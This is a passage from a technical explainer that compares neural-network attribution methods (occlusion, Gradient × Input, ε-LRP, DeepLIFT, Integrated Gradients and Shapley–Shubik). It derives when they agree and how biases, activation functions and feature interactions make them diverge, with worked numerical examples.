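The proposition survives, with one exception, if we read it as a claim about all the methods together at every input. Suppose that occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$. Removing all the features lowers the score by the sum of all the attributions, and removing all except feature $i$ lowers it by the same sum without $R_i$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $R_i$ equals the score with only feature $i$ present, minus the score with none. This depends on $x_i$ alone, so we can call it $h_i(x_i)$, and the model must have the form

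$$S(x) = S(0) + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

If Gradient × Input satisfies Sensitivity-1 as well, then $x_i h_i'(x_i) = h_i(x_i)$ at every input. Dividing by $x_i$ shows that the slope at each point equals the average slope between zero and that point. This average is constant on each side of zero because its derivative is $(x_i h_i' - h_i)/x_i^2 = 0$. Each $h_i$ is therefore a straight line on each side of zero, possibly with different slopes.

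If the model is smooth at zero, the two slopes are equal and the model is linear. Otherwise the exception applies, as it does for $S = |x_1| + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is not linear. At $(-3, 2)$, occlusion, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients all attribute 3 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, and the other two methods do as well if each function has its own unit. The exception does not arise if no feature can be negative, as with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

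Agreement at a single input does not show that the model is linear. For $S = 2x^2 - x^3$, occlusion and Gradient × Input are both 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 2$ occlusion is 0 and Gradient × Input is −8.

Completeness does not imply linearity either, even if it holds everywhere. Sarpong and Commey state that Gradient × Input is complete only when the model is linear, but $S = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ is a counterexample. At $(3, 4)$ the score is 5, the slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, and Gradient × Input gives 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. The attributions also add up to the score at every other input except zero, where the slopes do not exist. The slopes are constant along the line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients also gives 1.8 and 3.2, whereas Occlusion gives only 1 and 2. Many ReLU networks without additive constants also have constant slopes along such lines.

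### Conditions weaker than linearity

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients agree on any model without interactions, however curved, even when the five methods do not all agree. In such a model, the slope for feature $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so its average is the same whether the other features move or stay fixed. Both methods therefore return $h_i(x_i) - h_i(\bar{x}_i)$.

Sun and Sundararajan show that only one set of attributions is possible on such a model if the method is complete and meets two other requirements. The attributions for a sum of functions must be the sums of the attributions for each function, and a feature that a function does not use must get zero. We can split the model into its one-feature functions, and by completeness each function's whole change then goes to its only feature. Gradient × Input meets both requirements but is not complete, so it can give 2 and 8 in the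 example with squares.

If a model has interactions between features, occlusion and Integrated Gradients disagree at some input. If they agreed at every input, occlusion would have to be complete, because Integrated Gradients is. For two features and a zero baseline, this means that $S(x_1, x_2) = S(x_1, 0) + S(0, x_2) - S(0, 0)$, which is a sum of one-feature functions. With more features, the same argument rules out interactions between pairs when the other features are zero, then interactions among three features, and so on.

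Even in a model with interactions, occlusion equals Gradient × Input for feature $i$ if the slope for that feature stays constant while only that feature moves to its baseline. This condition holds for every feature of what Sun and Sundararajan call a multilinear function, a sum of products in which no variable has a power above 1.

Their example is a firm that buys goods abroad. Its expenditure is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises from 4 to 90. We can compare three ways of dividing the rise of 86 among these factors, using the initial values as the baseline.

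| Variable | Final slope × change | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 18 | $90 - 72 = 18$ | 8.6 |
| Price | 82.5 | $90 - 7.5 = 82.5$ | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 30 | $90 - 60 = 30$ | 15.1 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 86 |

Sun and Sundararajan use the first column to show how badly slopes at a single point can violate completeness, yet these slopes predict the effect of each removal exactly. The excess of 44.5 arises because occlusion counts each interaction once for every variable involved, so a more accurate estimate of occlusion would not reduce it.

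A different kind of perturbation, the Shapley–Shubik method, does reproduce Integrated Gradients in this example. It moves the variables from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages the change in output from each variable's move over all possible orders. The last column shows these averages over the six orders of three variables. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every choice of baseline and input exactly when the model is the sum of a multilinear function and one-feature functions. The earlier example $S = x_1^2 x_2$ is not of this form, because the curvature in $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. At $(2, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 8 and 4, while the Shapley–Shubik method gives 6 and 6.

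## When do Gradient × Input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT give the same result?

On a nonlinear network, ε-LRP and Gradient × Input still give identical attributions if every activation function is a ReLU. DeepLIFT matches them if, in addition, the baseline is zero and the network has no biases (the constants that units add to their weighted inputs). Under those conditions, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions, but occlusion can still differ from all four.

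A network with two hidden units is enough to show the agreement and how a bias ends it:

$$S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

We call the two hidden units the difference unit and the sum unit. At the input $(3, 2)$ with $b = -0.5$, the difference unit outputs $3 - 2 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the sum unit outputs 5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 + 5 = 6$.

### Two rules for passing the score backwards

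Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It gives every unit a share of the score, its relevance, starting with the whole score at the output. Suppose that unit $j$ computes the weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$ and outputs $f(z_j)$, where $f$ is the activation function. The ε rule then gives unit $i$ in the layer before it the relevance

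$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, r_j$$

Each unit $j$ thus divides its relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its weighted sum.

In the example, the relevances of the difference and sum units are their contributions to the score, 1 and 5. If we ignore ε, the difference unit passes $\tfrac{3}{0.5} \times 1 = 6$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-2}{0.5} \times 1 = -4$ to $x_2$. The remaining $\tfrac{-0.5}{0.5} \times 1 = -1$ is assigned to its bias. The sum unit passes 3 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The totals are 9 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, which add up to 7, and adding the bias's −1 gives the score of 6.

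Ancona and colleagues print the formula with the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input and make the denominator for the difference unit $3 - 2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. In their proof, they count the bias once, as above.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline input as well as the actual one. It starts with the difference $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$ at the output and passes it back with the rule

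$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}(x_i - \bar{x}_i)}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}\, r_j$$

where a bar marks a value from the baseline run. The bias is part of both $z_j$ and $\bar{z}_j$, so it cancels.

With a zero baseline, the difference unit has a weighted sum of −0.5 and an output of 0. The sum unit also outputs 0, so DeepLIFT distributes the whole score of 6 between the inputs. The difference unit's weighted sum rises by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5; $x_1$ contributes 3 to this rise and $x_2$ contributes −2. The unit's relevance is 1, so it passes 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The sum unit again passes 3 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, which gives totals of 6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

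### One backward pass, three slopes

The linear case relied on a result of Ancona and colleagues: both rules compute an ordinary gradient, except that a ratio replaces the slope of each activation function. To compute a derivative by the chain rule, we can follow every path from a feature to the output, multiply the weights and the slopes $f'(z)$ of the activation functions along each path, and add up the products. Ancona and colleagues replace $f'(z)$ with some other function $g(z)$ and write the result as

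$$\frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_i} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big)$$

where $P_i$ is the set of paths from feature $i$ to the output. Their Proposition 1 covers ε-LRP and their Proposition 2 covers DeepLIFT.

| Method | Attribution | $g(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$ | $f'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP | $x_i\,\partial^g S/\partial x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ |
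| DeepLIFT | $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\partial^g S/\partial x_i$ | $\big(f(z) - f(\bar{z})\big)/(z - \bar{z})$ |

On a graph of the activation function, $f'(z)$ is the slope of the tangent at the unit's actual weighted sum. DeepLIFT uses the slope of the line from the baseline point on the curve to the actual point. ε-LRP uses the slope of the line from the origin to the actual point, even if the curve does not pass through the origin.

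The proof of Proposition 1 works back from the output one layer at a time and treats ε as negligible. The output unit $c$ has relevance $S = f(z_c)$. The ε rule gives a unit $i$ just before it the relevance

$$\frac{w_{ci} x_i}{z_c} f(z_c) = x_i\, w_{ci}\, g(z_c)$$

which is $x_i$ times the modified derivative. Now suppose that $r_j = x_j\,\partial^g S/\partial x_j$ holds for every unit $j$ in some layer. For a unit $i$ in the layer before it,

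$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{z_j}\, x_j \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\, \frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_j} = x_i \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i}$$

The middle step uses $x_j = f(z_j)$, where $x_j$ is the output of unit $j$. The last step is the modified chain rule. The formula therefore holds for every layer back to the input features.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) already gave most of the argument for DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They define a multiplier as a unit's contribution divided by the unit's change from its baseline value, and prove that multipliers combine along paths exactly as derivatives do. The multiplier of a weighted sum is the weight, and the multiplier of an activation function is the ratio in the table. When a unit is so close to its baseline value that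 the denominator is nearly zero, they use the ordinary derivative instead.

The reformulation also makes the methods easier to program. Software for training networks already applies the chain rule, so a programmer only has to replace the derivative of each activation function with the appropriate ratio.

### When the slopes are equal

For a ReLU with a positive weighted sum $z$, the ratio $f(z)/z = z/z = 1$ equals the slope. When $z$ is negative, the ratio and the slope are both 0. ε-LRP and Gradient × Input therefore give the same attributions in a ReLU network, whatever its weights and biases. This is the first part of Proposition 3.

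Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had already proved this result in *Not Just A Black Box* by applying the LRP rule to two successive layers. Each intermediate unit's activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the weights. Ancona and colleagues also credit *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016).

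In a ReLU network, the ε rule of LRP computes the derivatives of the score with respect to the input and multiplies them by the input. This is surprising because Bach and colleagues had presented LRP as an alternative to these derivatives, arguing that they have no direct relationship to the value of the score and so cannot explain it.

The 2016 proof is stated for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. If $f(z)/z = f'(z)$ holds for every $z$, the ratio must be constant on each side of zero, by the same argument as for $h_i$ in the proof about additivity, so the function consists of two straight lines that meet at the origin. ReLU has this form, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. A ReLU capped at 6 does not, because at $z = 8$ the ratio is 0.75 while the slope is 0.

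ε-LRP and DeepLIFT give the same result if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and $f(0) = 0$ (Proposition 3, second part). Every unit is then zero in the baseline run, so DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to $f(z)/z$, the ratio ε-LRP uses. Both tanh and ReLU satisfy $f(0) = 0$.

| Methods that agree | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|
| ε-LRP and Gradient × Input | ReLU or leaky ReLU units; negligible ε; biases kept in the denominator |
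| ε-LRP and DeepLIFT | No biases; $f(0) = 0$; zero baseline; negligible ε |
| DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input | ReLU or leaky ReLU units; no biases; zero baseline |
| Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input | Score proportional to the scale of the input; zero baseline |

A ReLU network without biases meets the last condition, so all four methods give the same result for it if the baseline is zero and ε is negligible.

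### What a bias changes

The slopes of the example network at $(3, 2)$ are $2 + 1 = 3$ for $x_1$ and $-2 + 1 = -1$ for $x_2$, with or without the bias. Gradient × Input is therefore $(9, -2)$ in both cases.

| Method | $b = 0$ (score 7) | $b = -0.5$ (score 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | $(9, -2)$ | $(9, -2)$ |
| ε-LRP | $(9, -2)$ | $(9, -2)$ |
| DeepLIFT | $(9, -2)$ | $(6, 0)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(9, -2)$ | $(6, 0)$ |
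| Occlusion | $(5, -2)$ | $(4, -2)$ |

Without the bias, both units are on all the way from zero to the input, so the slopes that Integrated Gradients averages are constant. With $b = -0.5$, the weighted sum of the difference unit is $\alpha - 0.5$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along this line, so the unit is off for the first half. The average slope is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 = 0$ for $x_2$. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs, 3 and 2, gives the attributions $(6, 0)$. DeepLIFT gets the same factor of one half from its ratio, $(0.5 - 0)/(0.5 - (-0.5))$.

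Occlusion gives a different result even without the bias, because setting $x_1$ to zero changes the weighted sum of the difference unit from 1 to −2 and switches it off. The score falls from 7 to 2, a drop of 5. The kink formula gives the same answer. The unit switches off at $x_1 = 2$, where the slope changes by 2, so Gradient × Input exceeds occlusion by $2 \times 2 = 4$. With $b = -0.5$, the kink moves to 2.5 and the excess rises to 5, so occlusion gives 4. Removing $x_2$ leaves both units on, so its occlusion is −2 with or without the bias. The agreement of four methods on 9 is therefore no evidence that removing $x_1$ would lower the score by 9. All four use slopes from the line between zero and the input, and none measures the effect of removing $x_1$ alone.

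DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input can agree even when a unit has a bias. With $b = +0.5$, the difference unit is on at both the baseline and the input, and DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and Gradient × Input all give $(9, -2)$ again. DeepLIFT's ratio for a ReLU differs from the slope at the input only if the unit is on at either the baseline or the input and off at the other.

Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which a unit switches off. Both input features go from a baseline of 0 to −1, the unit's output falls from 2 to 0, and the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient at the input is zero for both features, so Gradient × Input attributes nothing to either. DeepLIFT divides the fall of 0.4 between them as −0.13 and −0.27.

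Gradient × Input and ε-LRP can also change abruptly when a unit switches on. Shrikumar et al. (2017) consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the score and all attributions are zero. At $x = 10.1$, the score is 0.1, but Gradient × Input and ε-LRP attribute 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT attributes 0.1 to $x$, as does occlusion.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes the bias in ε-LRP as absorbing relevance. The sum of the feature attributions omits the absorbed part. The version of the rule that leaves biases out of the denominator avoids this but no longer matches Gradient × Input. In the example with $b = -0.5$, it gives $(6, 0)$, which happens to match DeepLIFT. With $b = +0.5$, it gives $(12, -4)$, which matches none of the other methods.

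### Why Integrated Gradients agrees without biases

If we double the input to a ReLU network that has no biases, every weighted sum doubles, every unit stays on or off as before, and the score doubles. More generally, $S(\alpha x) = \alpha S(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives $\alpha\,\partial_i S(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\partial_i S(x)$, so the slope is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. The average slope that Integrated Gradients uses is therefore the slope at the input. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ instead, and setting $\alpha = 1$, gives Euler's theorem:

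$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i S(x) = S(x)$$

Gradient × Input is thus complete for such a network, which means the derivatives are directly related to the score. Bach and colleagues had ruled out this relationship for functions in general.

With biases, the score scales in this way only if we scale the biases together with the input. Euler's theorem then has an additional term for each bias:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i S(x) + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j} = S(x)$$

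In the example with $b = -0.5$, the features contribute 7 and the bias contributes $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$, giving the score of 6. The bias contribution equals the relevance that the biases absorb in ε-LRP.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove more generally that if multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the score by $\alpha^k$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline is Gradient × Input divided by $k$. This is why Gradient × Input was twice as large as Integrated Gradients for $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and three times as large for $x_1^2 x_2$ in the earlier examples.

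To test the result on image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues trained three standard networks on ImageNet photographs, each with and without biases. They measured how far Gradient × Input was from Integrated Gradients, relative to the size of the attributions. Accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
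|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences remaining without biases come from approximating the integral with a finite number of points. On AlexNet without biases, a single gradient scored within 0.04 of Integrated Gradients with 128 points on each of four tests of attribution quality.

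Removing the biases reduced accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points in these networks, but Hesse and colleagues do not claim that it is always harmless. The shortcut also fixes the baseline at zero, even where another baseline would suit the data better. It does not help explain an existing network with biases, because removing them would change the scores.

### DeepLIFT as Integrated Gradients in one pass

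DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both gave $(6, 0)$ in the example with a bias, and they would agree for any value of $b$. As the features move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, each hidden unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate. The average slope of the unit's activation function along this line is therefore the total change in the unit's output divided by the total change in its weighted sum, which is the ratio DeepLIFT uses. The two methods agree for any activation function and any baseline if the network has only one layer of activation functions and the score is a weighted sum of their outputs.

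Deng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for one layer of a deeper network and describe DeepLIFT as a layerwise Integrated Gradients. But applying Integrated Gradients to each layer separately differs from applying it to the whole network, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, while Integrated Gradients averages the products of their slopes.

The difference appears as soon as a second layer of ReLUs follows the first:

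$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big)$$

The score is 3 at $(3, 2)$ and 0 at the zero baseline. DeepLIFT's ratio is $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for the inner unit that receives $x_1$, 1 for the inner unit that receives $x_2$, and $\tfrac{3}{4}$ for the outer unit. DeepLIFT therefore attributes $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.5$ to $x_1$ and $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.5$ to $x_2$.

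The outer unit is on only for the last 60% of the line from zero to the input, and both inner units are on throughout that stretch. The average slope is therefore 0.6 for each feature, and Integrated Gradients gives 1.8 and 1.2. Both pairs add up to 3, so a completeness check would not reveal the disagreement.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients usually gave highly correlated results in their tests, especially on simple networks. In these cases, DeepLIFT can approximate Integrated Gradients with a forward pass on the baseline and one modified backward pass, instead of many gradient computations. The approximation failed in recurrent networks that multiply the outputs of units together.

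### Other activation functions

With activation functions other than ReLU, the three ratios can differ greatly. The last column below uses a baseline at which the unit's weighted sum is zero.

| Activation function | $z$ | Gradient × Input: $f'(z)$ | ε-LRP: $f(z)/z$ | DeepLIFT with $\bar{z} = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GELU | 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
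| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

For tanh, the ratio that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT use accounts for the flattening of the curve. In the earlier example, $S = \tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, both methods give $2 \times 0.482 = 0.964$, the same value as occlusion.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, also passes through the origin. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT therefore still agree if there are no biases and the baseline is zero, but Gradient × Input differs from both. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so at $z = -1$ its slope is negative while its ratio of output to input is positive. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP then pass back contributions with opposite signs through the same unit.

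Sigmoid and softplus do not pass through the origin. At $z = 0$, sigmoid is 0.5 and softplus is 0.693, so $f(z)/z$ grows without limit in magnitude as $z$ approaches zero. For a sigmoid, this ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and about −50 at $z = -0.01$, although the output hardly changes between these points. In ε-LRP, only ε limits the ratio. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by subtracting the output at the baseline, which makes its ratio an average slope, and an average slope cannot exceed the steepest slope of the curve.

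Ancona and colleagues trained networks with these functions to classify handwritten digits and found that ε-LRP concentrated the attributions on a few pixels. They suggest that the unbounded ratio causes this, but they did not test this explanation separately. If a sigmoid occurs only at the output, one can easily avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum that enters the sigmoid instead of its output, as Shrikumar and colleagues did.

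### Units that multiply each other

The modified chain rule applies to networks that combine units by weighted sums. Some networks also multiply the outputs of units. For example, an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, multiplies by gates to control how much it remembers. Ancona and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show that DeepLIFT can lose completeness when outputs are multiplied.

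At $(3, 2)$ the function is $2 \times 2 = 4$, and at the zero baseline it is 0, so the attributions should add up to 4. DeepLIFT's ratios for the two ReLUs are $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and 1. If we use the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, as their formulation does, the derivative with respect to each ReLU's output is the other ReLU's output, which is 2. The attributions are then $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$ for $x_2$, or 8 in total. Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4.

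DeepLIFT counts the product twice because the derivative for each factor holds the other at its full value. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues gave a separate rule for products, which uses the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values. In this example the average is 1 instead of 2, so the attributions become 2 and 2. This restores completeness, but the attributions still differ from those of Integrated Gradients. The product rule gives equal credit to the two ReLU outputs, whereas Integrated Gradients also reflects that the first ReLU stays off until a third of the way along the line.

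### Claims of equivalence that are too broad

Only Proposition 3 connects DeepLIFT with Gradient × Input. It does so through ε-LRP, and it requires ReLU units, no biases and a zero baseline. Proposition 2 expresses DeepLIFT as the product of the input difference and a modified derivative, not the ordinary gradient. Some descriptions of these methods leave out the conditions. For example, *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, states that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input and cites Ancona and colleagues for this.

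The tutorial's own example of saturation, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, contradicts the claim that the methods are always equivalent. At $x = 2$ with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives 1, whereas Gradient × Input gives 0. Nielsen and colleagues note that DeepLIFT was designed to deal with such cases, which it could not do if it always gave the same result as Gradient × Input.

The equivalences also depend on which version of LRP or DeepLIFT one uses. Koenen and Wright point out that not all variants count as gradient-based methods. For example, the αβ-rule of LRP divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive contributions receive relevance. In the example network without a bias, the difference unit then passes its entire relevance of 2 to $x_1$, and the attributions are $(5, 2)$ instead of $(9, -2)$. The feature $x_2$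 appears to support the score, although removing it would raise the score by 2.

Practitioners often combine several rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) uses the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers before it. A large ε in the final layer alone would only rescale the heatmap, because all relevance comes from one output unit and so shrinks by the same factor. In earlier layers, a large ε would also change the relative sizes of the attributions. If we use $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers of the example network without a bias, the attributions become $(4.81, -0.29)$, and their sum is more than a third below the score of 7.

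DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced because positive and negative contributions can cancel inside a unit, which hides their effects. The rule averages the effect of the positive contributions with and without the negative ones present, then does the same for the negative contributions. For the example network without a bias, RevealCancel and the Shapley–Shubik method both give $(7, 0)$.

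## What does each method do with curvature and interactions?

The terms of a polynomial make it easy to see which features produced each part of its value. In $S = x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, the score is 10, with 4 from the square, which depends only on $x_1$, and 6 from the product, which depends on both features. With a zero baseline, Gradient × Input attributes 14 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, occlusion attributes 10 and 6, and Integrated Gradients attributes 7 and 3. The results differ only because the methods assign different shares of the two terms to each feature.

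Deng and colleagues applied the same accounting to neural networks by replacing a network with its Taylor series, which is a polynomial. They covered seven methods in 2020 and fourteen in 2021, and reworked the fourteen-method version in 2023.

### Sorting the terms

The 2023 version expands the score around the baseline. Every term of the series then has the form

$$c\,(x_1 - \bar{x}_1)^{k_1} (x_2 - \bar{x}_2)^{k_2} \cdots (x_N - \bar{x}_N)^{k_N}$$

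where the coefficient $c$ comes from a derivative at the baseline and the exponents $k_i$ are whole numbers. A first-order term contains one feature with exponent 1. A term with one feature and a higher exponent represents curvature. A term with two or more features represents an interaction.

For each feature $i$, let $\psi_i$ be the sum of all terms that contain only that feature. For each group $G$ of two or more features, let $J_G$ be the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in $G$. The score is then

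$$S(x) = S(\bar{x}) + \sum_i \psi_i + \sum_{G} J_G$$

Deng and colleagues prove that one can compute $J_G$ without any derivatives, by running the network with some features at their baseline values. For two features and a zero baseline, the formula is

$$J_{\{1,2\}} = S(x_1, x_2) - S(x_1, 0) - S(0, x_2) + S(0, 0)$$

In the polynomial this gives $10 - 4 - 0 + 0 = 6$, the value of the product. For a larger group, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset of the group. Game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend, which measures what a coalition achieves beyond what its smaller coalitions achieve. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the formula is practical only for small groups.

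### The share that each method assigns

The slopes of the polynomial at $(2, 3)$ are $2x_1 + x_2 = 7$ and $x_1 = 2$, so Gradient × Input gives $2 \times 7 = 14$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. The slope of $x_1^2$ is $2x_1$, and multiplying by $x_1$ gives $2x_1^2$, twice the original term. The product $x_1x_2$ has exponent 1 in both features, so each feature receives its full value of 6.

Setting $x_1$ to zero deletes both terms and lowers the score from 10 to 0. Setting $x_2$ to zero deletes only the product and leaves 4. Occlusion therefore attributes 10 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$. A term vanishes when any of its features is set to zero, whatever the exponent, so occlusion counts the square once and the product twice, once for each feature.

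Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the path from zero to the input. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the slopes are $7\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so their averages are 3.5 and 1, and the attributions are $2 \times 3.5 = 7$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$. $x_1$ receives the square term once and half of the product term, and $x_2$ receives the other half.

| Method | $x_1$: square + product | $x_2$: product | Sum of attributions |
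|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | $8 + 6 = 14$ | 6 | 20 |
| Occlusion | $4 + 6 = 10$ | 6 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | $4 + 3 = 7$ | 3 | 10 |

The same reasoning works for any term. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ brings down the exponent $k_i$, so Gradient × Input multiplies the term by $k_i$. Integrated Gradients divides this result by the sum of all the exponents, which is the rule of Hesse and colleagues applied to a single term.

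| Method | Share of a term that goes to feature $i$ | Shares of $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | $k_i$ | 2, 1, 2 |
| Occlusion | 1 if the term contains feature $i$, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | $k_i$ divided by the sum of the exponents | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1 divided by the number of features in the term | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The example in the last column comes from Deng and colleagues, who use it to contrast Integrated Gradients with the Shapley–Shubik method. In their formula for Integrated Gradients, each feature's share of an interaction depends on the exponents, not the values. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, each feature receives 3, although the second value is larger. The formula therefore does not support their claim that Integrated Gradients favours white pixels by giving more of an interaction to pixels with larger values. A black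 pixel does receive nothing if the baseline is black, but the same is true of the Shapley–Shubik method.

Their entry for Gradient × Input contains only the first-order term at the input. It differs from the first row of the table because of the mismatch of expansion points described earlier.

DeepLIFT's shares depend on how the network computes the score. Suppose a single unit adds two features and squares the sum. At $(2, 3)$ the output is 25, which expands to $x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2 = 4 + 12 + 9$. DeepLIFT divides the 25 in the proportion 2 to 3, giving 10 and 15. Integrated Gradients gives each feature its own squared term and half of the interaction term, so the shares are the same, $4 + 6 = 10$ and $9 + 6 = 15$. In 2020, Deng and colleagues criticised DeepLIFT for pooling the higher-order terms of all features and dividing them in proportion to the weighted inputs. In 2023 they showed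 that, within one layer, this division splits each term among its features in proportion to their exponents, as Integrated Gradients does.

### Does occlusion contain interactions?

The study-room example showed that the interactions in a single feature's occlusion depend on the point of expansion. The 2020 and 2021 papers expand at the input, where the occlusion contains no interactions, while the 2023 paper expands at the baseline, where it contains all of the feature's interactions. The polynomial shows which terms the interaction ends up in.

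Expanded at the input $(2, 3)$, the fall in score when both features go to zero is

$$10 = 14 + 6 - 4 - 6$$

The 14 and 6 are the first-order terms. The −4 corrects for the curvature in $x_1$, and the −6 is the interaction, which appears only when both features move. Occlusion moves one feature at a time, so it omits the interaction and gives $14 - 4 = 10$ for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. Integrated Gradients includes the same terms as occlusion but also splits the interaction equally between the two features, which gives $14 - 4 - 3 = 7$ for $x_1$ and $6 - 3 = 3$ for $x_2$.

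The first-order term of 14 already includes the interaction, as the book's slope did in the full room. Of the slope of 7, 4 comes from the square and 3 from the current value of $x_2$.

With more than two features, the expansion point can even change which features interact. The study-room score was 3 for a book plus 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. Starting from the empty room, there is a single interaction, worth 2, among all three objects. Adding only a desk and a lamp changes nothing, so those two do not interact. Starting from the full room, removing the desk or the lamp lowers the score by 2, but removing both also lowers it by 2, not 4. The desk and the lamp do interact here, because once one is missing, the other no longer matters. The complete expansion at the full room is

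$$5 = (5 + 2 + 2) - (2 + 2 + 2) + 2$$

with three first-order terms, an interaction for each of the three pairs, and one among all three objects. A claim that two features interact is thus incomplete without the state of the other features.

### Is it a fault to count an interaction twice?

Deng and colleagues use the shares to judge attribution methods by three principles. A method should account for nearly all the terms of the series, give no part of a term to a feature outside that term, and divide each term into shares that add up to the whole term. They judge that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley–Shubik method satisfy all three. Gradient × Input fails the first because it uses only first-order terms, and occlusion fails the third because it assigns an interaction among three features three times, once to each feature.

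Occluding patches of an image also violates the second principle. Every pixel in a patch is assigned the effect of removing the whole patch, so a pixel the network ignores gets credit for its neighbours' effect.

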